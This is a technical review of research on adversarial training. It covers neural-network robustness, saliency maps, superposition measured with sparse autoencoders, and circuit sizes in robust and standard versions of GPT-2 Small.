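Noise in the recordings lowers the correlation between observers. To correct for this, Qian and colleagues split each observer's set of neurons or units into halves, then divided the correlation between observers by the geometric mean of the two observers' split-half correlations. If two observers correlate at 0.20, and their halves correlate at 0.50 and 0.90, the corrected value is 0.20 / √(0.50 × 0.90) ≈ 0.30.

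The brain data came from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight classes. The recordings for each monkey covered 100 neurons in V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, two later stages of visual processing. The networks were 43 standard ones trained on ImageNet, nine robust ones, and 13 trained on larger datasets.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
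| Standard networks with monkeys | 0.29 |
| Robust networks with monkeys | 0.27 |
| Networks trained on larger datasets with monkeys | 0.24 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made networks agree with one another more than the two monkeys did, but it brought them no closer to the monkeys. Their match to the monkeys fell from 0.29 to 0.27, a drop too small to matter much. The robust networks did not score higher even though adversarial training usually lowers accuracy and, among standard networks, those with lower ImageNet accuracy tended to match the monkeys better.

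The high agreement between robust networks is compatible with the falling agreement that Klabunde and colleagues found, which they measured using each network's own last layer. Qian and colleagues instead fitted a new direction for every pair of classes. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the last layer, they too found that robust networks agree well.

Two monkeys and 200 neurons are a small sample, and the images may not mean the same thing to a monkey as to a person. A robust network could also resemble human vision in ways this measure misses, such as in its sensitivity to tiny changes in an image. But the result still counts against the general claim that robust features are more brain-like. People can recognise a pattern that a robust network uses even if their own visual system weights it differently.

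### Cleaner input gradients

A saliency map colours each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would affect the network's output, as measured by the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel. Maps of standard networks look like noise scattered over the whole image, while maps of robust networks often highlight a small number of pixels, many of them along the object's outline.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer the most developed explanation so far of why the maps are sparse. It starts from an attacker who may change each pixel by up to ε. For small ε, the most that the attacker can raise an output f is given by

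$$\max_{|\delta_i| \leq \varepsilon} f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Training against this attacker therefore penalises the sum of the absolute gradients. Statisticians have long used penalties of this form to push most of a model's weights to zero.

The gradient of a classifier's output over four pixels could be (1, 0, 0, 0) or (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1, they can raise the output by 0.1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so training favours the concentrated gradient. If the limit of 0.1 applies instead to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the attacker can raise the output by 0.1 in both cases, and training favours neither.

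Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the numbers of images and hidden units grow, and the attack limit and the usual penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, adversarial training selects one with the smallest combination of average gradient and complexity. The proof covers a close relative of ordinary adversarial training that is identical to it only for certain loss functions.

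In much deeper networks, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, training with stronger attacks gave smaller gradients, with a larger share of pixels below a fixed threshold. That share would rise even if the whole gradient shrank uniformly. Hoyer sparsity is a better test because it measures how concentrated the gradient is regardless of its overall size, and it rose too. As the theory predicts, it did not rise in networks trained against attacks limited by Euclidean distance.

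This last result limits what the theory can explain. Engstrom and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both trained their networks with Euclidean limits, so sparse gradients can't explain the recognisable pictures or the preference for shape. The penalty also doesn't depend on which pixels keep a large gradient, so it explains why there are few of them but not why they tend to lie on the object. Explaining their location also requires a fact about photographs, probably that the patterns hardest for an attacker to reverse are large, visible ones such as outlines.

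An adversarially trained network's sparse map isn't necessarily more faithful than a standard network's noisy one. In both, the gradient correctly gives the effect of a tiny change to each pixel, but it doesn't necessarily show what produced the output. For example, suppose a network's score is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1, where x₁ and x₂ are the brightnesses of two pixels, and both are 1. A tiny change to either pixel has no effect, so the map is blank, even though setting both pixels to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

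## Whether adversarial training reduces the number of features a network stores

When a layer stores more features than it has units, the features have to share units, so a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. If adversarial training left a network with fewer features, they could share units less, which might explain why people often find robust networks easier to interpret. Adversarial training does reduce the number of features in small artificial networks, but measurements in image classifiers conflict.

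### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a network can store more features than a layer has dimensions, which they called superposition. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's space instead of to a unit. A layer with two units has only two directions at right angles to each other, but it can store three features if their directions are 120° apart:

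| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 responds to all three features and unit 2 to two of them, so neither has a single meaning.

To estimate a feature's strength, the network multiplies the layer's activations by the feature's direction, adds up the results and sets a negative total to zero. If only A is present, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0) and the totals for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative totals to zero gives the correct strengths, 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the network estimates a strength of only 0.5 for each.

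The error comes from interference, the effect of one feature on the reading of another. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, and h is the list of activations, the reading for feature j is

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the correct strength, and the sum is the interference. Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning each one is absent from most inputs, because then few terms in the sum are nonzero at once.

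### How small overlaps add up under attack

An attacker can activate features in combinations that natural inputs rarely contain. Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. Their directions can't all be at right angles, and the root mean square of their overlaps vⱼ · vᵢ must be at least 0.2. If every overlap is 0.2 or −0.2, the attacker can change each of the 99 other features by 0.01, raising those whose overlap with the target feature is positive and lowering the rest. Each change shifts the target's reading by 0.002, and together they shift it by about 0.2.

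The total length of this change is about 0.1. A change of the same length to the target feature alone would shift its reading by only 0.1, and 99 changes with random signs would typically shift it by about 0.02. A network can learn a negative bias that cancels interference of the usual size, but an attacker creates much more interference than that. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that an attacker can do this at every layer, so the errors accumulate. Goodfellow and colleagues used similar arithmetic to explain attacks on many pixels, but here the small contributions come from overlapping features.

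*Toy Models of Superposition* reports that, as superposition formed, small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attack. Elhage and colleagues predicted that robust networks would have to store fewer features, would perform worse as a result, and might be easier to interpret. They tried adversarial training only briefly.

### Adversarial training in toy networks

Gorton and Lewis tested the prediction in a network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

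$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W is one feature's direction, and the loss is the squared difference between x and x′. The researchers know the true features because they generated the data, so they can measure superposition directly. They add up the squared lengths of the columns and divide the total by the number of hidden units. A learned feature's column has a length of about 1, so the result is roughly the number of features per dimension.

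One experiment used sparsity to control superposition in 30 networks. The chance that a feature was present in an input ranged from 100% down to 10%. When features were sparser, networks stored more of them, and attacks could cause larger errors. The attacks changed each input by a tenth of the average input's length.

Changing sparsity is an imperfect way to control superposition, because it also changes the test data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparse networks look more robust than they are, since an attack has fewer active outputs to work on. To avoid this problem, they also trained a second group of networks at the same levels of sparsity on an even mix of natural and adversarial inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than the first group. In the pair of networks whose overlaps they plotted, the average interference between different features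 was about twice as high in the standard network as in the adversarially trained one.

The number of features explains only part of a network's vulnerability. Vulnerability dropped temporarily at the level of sparsity where features form opposite pairs. Each feature then overlaps with only one other, and when one of the pair is active, the network sets the other's negative reading to zero. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlaps are easier to attack than others.

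The measured number of features per dimension can also fall while the network still stores every feature. For example, if adversarial training shortened every column of W from length 1 to 0.9, the measure would fall by 19%. Showing that features disappear therefore requires counting them individually.

### The 70 features that disappear

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) counted the features dropped by networks of the same design, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, treating a feature as dropped if its column was shorter than 0.01. When all features were equally strong, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than standard ones at each of four sparsity levels from 0.78 to 0.90. Elimadi chose this range because the effect appears there. At 0.7 and below, both kinds of network drop most features, and at 0.98 and above, both keep all of them.

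To find out which features disappear, he multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every level of sparsity, while the standard network dropped no features at sparsity levels of 0.88 and 0.90.

The match is perfect, but the design makes it very likely. At a sparsity of 0.88, a feature is present 12% of the time, with a value between 0.88 and 1 before the multiplication. The attack may change an input by a tenth of the average input's length, which works out as follows:

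| Quantity at sparsity 0.88 | Size |
|---|---|
| A robust feature, when present | 5.3 to 6.0 |
| A non-robust feature, when present | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| All non-robust features in a typical input, combined length | about 0.55 |
| The attack's limit | about 1.03 |

The attack is five times the maximum size of any non-robust feature, so it can erase one or make one appear where it was absent. It can erase every non-robust feature in a typical input at once, while the weakest robust feature would still keep four fifths of its strength. Storing all 70 non-robust features can lower the average squared error on a natural input by at most about 0.3, but the attack alone has a squared length of about 1.06, before any overlaps amplify it. A network trained against such attacks therefore gains little from storing these features.

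The experiment confirms that when features compete for space, adversarial training removes those much smaller than the attack. It doesn't show that the non-robust features Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs disappear in the same way. Those features are patterns that predict a class, whereas Elimadi's network has no classes and only reconstructs its input. Elimadi acknowledges that his version is an approximation.

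His other explanation, that the dropped features also had the most harmful interference, is hard to assess. He rescaled the columns before measuring their overlaps, and training barely determines the direction of a column that is nearly zero. The formula he gives also compares the 20 hidden units with one another instead of the 100 features. The equal-strength experiment is therefore better evidence than the one with the perfect match, because its data give no reason to drop one feature rather than another.

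### Estimating superposition with sparse autoencoders

No one has a list of the true features of a real image classifier, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs h from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b), \qquad h' = W_{dec}z$$

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the layer's space, and together the columns form the SAE's dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries of z, ‖h − h′‖² + λΣ|zᵢ|. A TopK SAE drops this penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. For the two-unit layer above, an SAE with three entries could learn the directions of A, B and C, and then represent the activations (−0.5, 0.87) as "B at strength 1". But the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary,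 so it doesn't show how many features the network has.

Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on four ResNet-18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. One of the networks was trained in the standard way, and the other three were trained against attacks of total length 1, 3 and 5. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activations to the same mean and spread. With 8, 16 or 32 active entries, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

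They take this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer that holds more features with more overlap should be harder for an SAE to reconstruct, and they could think of no other cause. But the reconstruction error depends on how many features a typical image activates, and a network can store many features while activating only a few for each image. Klabunde and colleagues found that robust networks seem to ignore much of an image's background. A layer that responds to less of each image is easier to reconstruct, however many features it stores.

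Gorton and Lewis give the widths of the networks' four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, but the last stage of a ResNet-18 has only 512 channels. This leaves some doubt about which network or layers they measured, though it doesn't affect the direction of the result.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many SAE entries an image activates. If attacks work through interference, attacked images should activate more entries than natural images. In the last stage, natural images activated 126 entries on average, FGSM images 128 and PGD images 351. In the first layer, the averages were 36, 46 and 40. An earlier version of the chart exaggerated the differences because of a plotting error, which they corrected in September 2025.

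The jump to 351 fits their account, but an SAE may simply need more entries to describe anything unfamiliar. Dong and colleagues found that attacked images often have representations unlike those of any natural class. Comparing attacked images with equally unusual images that don't fool the network would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Networks that gain features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured superposition differently and found that adversarial training can increase it. They run many images through a network and its SAE and calculate pᵢ, the share of all SAE activation that belongs to entry i. The effective number of features, F, is then

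$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

H is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are equal. If three entries each have a third of the activation, F is 3, or 1.5 features per unit in a layer with two units. If the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, F falls to 1.9, although the layer stores the same three directions. F therefore depends on both how many features a network has and how evenly it uses them.

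Bereska and colleagues validated the measure on 100 toy networks that represent 20 features with five units. The SAE estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated from the networks' weights. In a separate test, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew, provided the penalty λ was at least 0.1. With a weaker penalty, it kept rising because the SAE split single features into ever finer ones. They recommend using F to compare networks measured in the same way, not as a literal count.

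They then trained networks against PGD attacks of increasing strength on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing in the same format, and on CIFAR-10. They varied both the number of classes and the size of the network. The direction of the effect depended on both:

- With two classes, the effective number of features grew to as much as twice the standard network's.
- With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%, especially in early layers.
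- Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them, even with ten classes.
- In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to 50% of their features, the middle layers stayed about the same, and the deep layers grew to as much as four times their original number. At a quarter of the normal width, the growth disappeared.

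Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can increase or reduce the number of features a network stores, depending on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. Networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, while those without it lose features. This would fit Mądry and colleagues' finding that robustness requires a larger network than ordinary accuracy does.

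The trends with task difficulty and network size are fairly clear, but the explanation for them is imprecise. There is no common scale for the demands of a task and the capacity of a network, so there is no way to predict whether a given network will gain or lose features. A single ResNet-18 gains them in some layers and loses them in others. With three classes, moderate attacks increased the number of features and stronger ones reduced it, and Bereska and colleagues do not explain why. Their statistical tests also pool counts from natural and attacked images, so some of the change may come from the images rather than from what the networks store.

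### Why the two ResNet-18 results disagree

Both studies used SAEs to compare standard and robust ResNet-18s, but they had little else in common:

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CIFAR-10, ten classes |
| Size of SAE dictionary | 8 times the layer's width | 4 times the layer's width |
| How the SAE keeps entries sparse | Fixed number of active entries | Penalty on the size of entries |
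| Quantity measured | Reconstruction error | Spread of activation over entries |
| Result in robust networks | Lower error | Fewer features in early layers, more in deep ones |

The difference in training images alone might explain the disagreement. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so a network of the same design has much less spare capacity when trained on ImageNet. By Bereska and colleagues' reasoning, adversarial training should then reduce the number of features on ImageNet even if it increases the number in the deep layers on CIFAR-10.

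The two measures can also give conflicting results for the same network. Suppose every image activates exactly ten features in each of two layers. The first layer uses the same ten for every image, while the second draws them from a pool of 500, all used equally often. A good SAE with ten active entries could reconstruct both layers well, but F would be at most 10 for the first and about 500 for the second. A robust network that used fewer features per image but more across all images could therefore have both a lower reconstruction error and a higher effective number of features.

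F could also change if adversarial training changed the overall size of a layer's activations, even if the features stayed the same. With a penalty of 0.1, an SAE lowers each entry by roughly 0.05. Three features with average strengths of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06 would shrink to 0.15, 0.05 and 0.01, which gives an F of 2.1. If the network's activations were all ten times as large, F would be 2.6. Gorton and Lewis rescaled the activations before training their SAEs, but Bereska and colleagues report no such step.

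*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that Gorton and Lewis used a different proxy for ResNet-18 than for their toy networks. The two studies being compared also use different measures from each other. Applying both measures to the same robust and standard networks, with rescaled activations, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

### Attacks that follow the overlaps

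Even if it is uncertain how adversarial training affects the number of features, superposition could still explain why standard networks are vulnerable. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* by predicting attacks from the overlaps between features.

In their toy task, each input holds some amount of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most. The network has to squeeze the evidence into m dimensions, with m smaller than k. An attack from class s to class t succeeds by raising t's score relative to s's. If W_e is the matrix that compresses the input and w_s and w_t are the directions of the two classes, the most efficient small change is

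$$\delta \propto W_e^T (w_t - w_s)$$

In a network where each class's evidence enters and leaves the layer along the same direction, the attack from class s to class t changes the evidence for class i in proportion to wᵢ · (w_t − w_s). Suppose the original class has the direction (1, 0) and the target has the direction (0, 1). If a third class has the direction (0.71, 0.71), the product is zero and the evidence for that class doesn't change. If the third class instead has the direction (0.71, −0.71), the changes to the original, target and third classes are in the proportions −1, 1 and −1.41. The largest change is then to the evidence for a class that is neither the original nor the target, which would look arbitrary to someone who sees only the input.

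Attacks found by PGD closely matched the prediction. Their cosine similarity to the predicted change was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about zero for random changes. With as many dimensions as classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. As the number of classes per dimension rose, accuracy under attack fell steadily:

| Size of the layer | One class per dimension | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
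|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The overlaps also explained which attacks transfer. When the evidence for different classes was unrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network fooled another. When neighbouring classes tended to appear together in the data, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. Such attacks complicate the distinction between bugs and patterns in the data because they depend on both the data and how the networks store the classes. The ensemble test of Crawford and colleagues would classify them as using shared patterns.

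Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, on classifying photographs. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and attacked the models. For each attack, they compared the effect on classes other than the original and the target with the effect they predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because when two numbers determine ten class scores, an attack that changes one score has to change most of the others in a fixed pattern.

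Another of their results limits what superposition in the last layer can explain. As they widened the narrow layer from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between class directions fell from about 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack hardly changed:

| Dimensions | Natural images | Blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
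| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability doesn't come from a general lack of capacity, in which case accuracy on attacked and corrupted images would have improved together. But removing most of the overlap did not make the networks robust. As a share of accuracy on natural images, accuracy under attack was slightly lower in the widest network (15%) than in the narrowest (20%). Earlier layers may still contain plenty of superposition, or the attacks may use some other weakness. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. They leave open how adversarial training changes the arrangement of features.

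### Fewer features and clearer features

Gorton and Lewis suggest that robust networks are easier to interpret because a network without superposition can give each feature its own unit. Bereska and colleagues' results are a problem for this explanation, because they found that adversarial training can increase the effective number of features in deep layers. Engstrom and colleagues made their recognisable pictures from one such layer, the last before the class scores. They used a larger network and different photographs than Bereska and colleagues, so the effective number of features may have fallen in their case. If it rose, the pictures became clearer even though the layer stored more features.

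Even if a network stores fewer features, each unit may still respond to more than one. For example, a layer with two units can store two features in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The features don't interfere because these directions are at right angles, but both units respond to both features. Bau and colleagues showed that randomly rotating a layer's representation preserves all its information but leaves fewer units that match a labeled concept. If adversarial training makes individual units easier to interpret, it must also affect how features line up with units, which none of the counts above measure.

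Giving a feature its own unit would not make it meaningful to people. A faint pattern that predicts "bird" would be just as hard to name. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may replace such patterns with richer features that people recognise, in which case what the features respond to would matter more than their number. They also suggest that the benefits may be limited to networks that do lose features. Deciding between these possibilities would require measuring both the number of features and how interpretable they are in the same networks.

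## Adversarial training in a language model: features and circuits in GPT-2 Small

Elimadi ended his study of toy networks by asking whether less superposition makes real robust models easier to interpret. A month later, his single-author preprint *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared standard and robust versions of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It measures the features in one layer and the size of the mechanism behind one simple behaviour.

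### Attacking embeddings instead of words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. But the model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding, and those numbers can change by any amount. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) therefore applied the attack to the embeddings.

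An attacker can also add or swap whole tokens, but finding the best ones takes a long search. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible endings of 20 tokens. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead let the attack shift the embedding E(vᵢ) of each token vᵢ by a small amount:

$$E(v_i) + \delta_i, \qquad \|\delta_i\| \leq \varepsilon$$

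Training this way took about 1/299 of the computation that an earlier method needed to train against added tokens.

The shifted embeddings usually don't match any real token, so no one could type such an attack. But Xhonneux and colleagues found that training on them made several chat models much more resistant to attacks written in real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It gives an upper limit on the harm prompt attacks can do to a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. That limit falls as training allows larger shifts.

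Both studies trained models to refuse harmful requests, whereas Elimadi's attack only makes the correct next token in ordinary web text less probable. He tested the resulting models only against attacks on embeddings, so "robust" here means only resistant to such attacks.

### Seven copies of one model

Elimadi trained seven copies of the published GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens of web text, in the same order. One copy, the standard model, minimised the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The other six minimised a mixture:

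$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{clean} + \alpha\,L_{adv}$$

L_adv is the loss after ten PGD steps on the embeddings. The attack could shift each embedding by 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding's length, and α was 0.2 or 0.5. The standard model was trained on the same extra data, so that data can't explain the differences.

He had first tried to train from scratch, but after 9.9 billion tokens the standard model was only 55.4% accurate on the task he wanted to study, where guessing would give 50%. Another model, trained against a one-step attack, had a loss of 1.20 under that attack and 24.70 under the ten-step one. He required the two losses to differ by no more than 0.10 to avoid selecting a model that only resists weak attacks.

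Four of the six adversarially trained copies passed. For his main comparison he chose the one least affected by attacks, which had the largest shifts and α = 0.5. The attack raised its loss by 0.362, and the standard model's by 1.642. On geometric average, the attack divided the probability assigned to the correct next token by about 1.4 in the robust model and 5.2 in the standard one.

### Choosing the right name

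The two models also had to be able to do the same task. Elimadi used indirect object identification, a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Its score is the logit difference, the raw output for the correct name minus that for the other name.

The standard model preferred the correct name in 99.6% of 1,000 sentences and the robust model in 99.4%. A narrow preference for "Mary" counts as much as a strong one, so a model could be weaker at this task and still score this high.

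Adversarial training did weaken the model on a second task, Greater-Than, in which it has to complete a range of years with a year later than the first. The score is the model's probability for later years minus its probability for the rest, so 1 is perfect. The standard model scored 0.671 and the robust model 0.442, and across the six copies the score fell as robustness rose. A weaker ability might need a smaller circuit, so Elimadi bases his main claim on the name task alone.

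### Circuits and faithfulness

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Each component can pass its output to later ones, and Elimadi counts 32,491 of these connections, or edges. A circuit is a subset of these components and edges responsible for a particular behaviour.

Wang and colleagues manually identified a circuit of 26 heads for the name task. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit still produced 87% of the full model's logit difference when they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages.

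Elimadi used an automatic method, EAP-IG. It runs the model on the original sentence and on a corrupted one with the names swapped, so that the correct answer becomes "John". For each edge, it estimates from gradients how much the score would change if the edge carried its value from the corrupted sentence. He then kept the k edges with the largest estimated effects, gave all the others their corrupted values, and calculated faithfulness from the score Y:

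$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k) - Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

Suppose the full model's score for "Mary" over "John" is 4 on the original sentence and −4 on the corrupted one. A circuit that scores 3.2 has a faithfulness of (3.2 + 4) / 8 = 90%. At 50%, a circuit scores the two names equally. At 85%, its score is 2.8, or 70% of the full model's, so these faithfulness percentages aren't comparable with the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported.

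### Fewer active features

Before looking at circuits, Elimadi trained SAEs on the activations entering block 8 of 12. Each SAE had a dictionary of 12,288 features and used an average of 32 per token. Over three training runs, the average squared reconstruction error was 1.160 for the standard model and 1.129 for the robust one, which is 2.65% lower. The robust model's error was also about 12% lower in the first run when every token's activations were rescaled to the same length, so the gap isn't just due to the overall size of the activations.

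All six adversarially trained models had a lower error than the standard one, but the error didn't always fall as robustness increased. At each of the three attack sizes, the model with α = 0.5 was more robust than the one with α = 0.2 but had a higher error. Elimadi describes this as a small irregularity between two models of nearly equal robustness, although it occurs at all three sizes.

The number of active features followed robustness more closely, falling steadily across the seven models as robustness rose. The standard model had 1,612 features that were active at least once at the names or at the end of the sentence, and the robust one had 1,196. The variation in activations, which can be measured without an SAE, became concentrated in fewer directions just as steadily as robustness rose.

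The count includes features that have nothing to do with choosing a name. Elimadi ranked the features by their estimated influence on the score. The top 343 accounted for 90% of the total influence in the standard model, and the top 276 did in the robust one. These are 21% and 23% of the active features, so influence is no more concentrated in the robust model, which has fewer active features. This doesn't mean that the robust model stores fewer features overall, because the count covers one narrow kind of sentence, whereas Bereska and colleagues estimated how many features a layer uses across a whole dataset. Elimadi also did not test whether people find the robust model's features easier to name.

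### How many edges each model needs

Researchers increasingly treat a low SAE error, or a short list of influential features, as a sign that a model's computation is easier to reverse-engineer. If that were generally true, the robust model should need fewer edges than the standard one at every level of faithfulness. Elimadi measured faithfulness at a series of circuit sizes:

| Edges kept | Standard | Robust |
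|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32% | 20% |
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

The standard model is ahead up to 512 edges, then almost stops improving until it has about half the graph. The next table gives the first circuit size that reached each level, both for this pair and for a second pair trained on FineWeb, a different collection of web text:

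| Faithfulness | Standard | Robust | Standard, FineWeb | Robust, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

Which model looks simpler can depend on the required faithfulness. In an invented example, model A has ten edges that contribute 8% each and a hundred that contribute 0.2% each, while model B has twenty edges that contribute 5% each. Reaching 70% takes 9 edges in A and 14 in B, but reaching 95% takes 85 in A and 19 in B. The standard GPT-2 resembles A, with a few strong edges and a long tail of weak ones. The robust model seems to have lost much of that tail, but Elimadi doesn't identify what the standard model's extra edges do.

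He calls a subgraph a real circuit only if its faithfulness is at least 85%, and calls anything less a partial subgraph. That cutoff is a convention. In the example with scores of 4 and −4, a subgraph with 70% faithfulness scores 1.6, so its output still favors "Mary".

The standard model's advantage at 70% is the main evidence that a cleaner representation can come with a larger mechanism, but this evidence is weak. The advantage reverses in the FineWeb pair, where the robust model never needs more edges than the standard one. In the main experiment, one of the four qualified robust models also reached 70% with 512 edges, the same number as the standard model.

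A comparison Elimadi doesn't make gives better evidence against the assumption. Two of the robust models were almost equally robust, with loss increases of 0.494 and 0.495. The one with the lower SAE reconstruction error (1.124 compared with 1.143) needed 2,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness, while the other needed 1,000. So even at high faithfulness, lower error didn't predict a smaller circuit. Elimadi tested no sizes between 1,000 and 2,000 edges, though, so the true difference could be small.

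The robust models' advantage is more consistent at high faithfulness. All four qualified models reached 90% with 1,000 or 2,000 edges and 95% with 2,000. But all four comparisons use the same standard model, and Elimadi didn't repeat that model's training to see how much its circuit size varies. The FineWeb pair is more useful as confirmation because it has its own standard model.

The size of the advantage is less certain. The main robust model reached 97% with 2,000 edges but fell to 92% with 4,000. If a circuit has to stay above 95% as edges are added, the robust model needs 8,000 edges and the standard model 16,000, a ratio of two to one instead of eight to one. On the Greater-Than task, both models first reached 90% with 256 edges. The robust model had an advantage only at 95%, where it needed 2,000 edges and the standard model needed 8,000.

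### Would other sentences give the same circuit?

Elimadi measured all these circuits on one set of 200 sentences. The standard model reached 89% with 2,000 edges, so a slightly different sample could halve the number of edges it needs to reach 90%. The gap between the models at 95% is less likely to depend on the sample, because the standard model had only reached 91% with 8,000 edges.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the circuits EAP-IG selects change considerably when the sentences change. They resampled the data 100 times for each of three tasks and three models, including GPT-2 Small. On average, two circuits for the same task and model shared 56% of their combined edges. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. These figures measure overlap in which edges are selected. The number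 of edges may vary less, but Elimadi didn't resample his sentences to check.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that GPT-2 Small uses different circuits for different sentence templates, even when the task is the same. Half of Elimadi's sentences introduce Mary before John, and half introduce John before Mary. If the standard model uses different edges for the two orders, a circuit that covers both has to include both sets. The robust model's circuit could then be smaller because it uses fewer edges for each order, or because it shares more edges between them. Measuring a separate circuit for each order would distinguish these explanations.

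A faithful circuit can also leave out parts the model can use. When Wang and colleagues switched off the main heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Elimadi looked for such backups, but in circuits of only 10 to 14 components, whose faithfulness was far below 85% for both models. The smaller edge counts therefore don't show that the robust model has fewer backups.

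No independent replication seems to have appeared yet. Elimadi says he will release the code, models and SAEs, so other researchers could repeat the edge counts on new sentences. Studying a larger model, or attacks on something other than embeddings, would require training new models.

### Other adversarially trained language models

Earlier work on BERT, a 2018 model that reads whole sentences at once, found a different benefit. Fine-tuning BERT for a task makes its higher layers somewhat worse at representing syntax, and *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (2021) reports that adversarial training reduces this effect. Adversarial training may therefore preserve information that ordinary fine-tuning would remove, even when it leaves fewer features active on one task.

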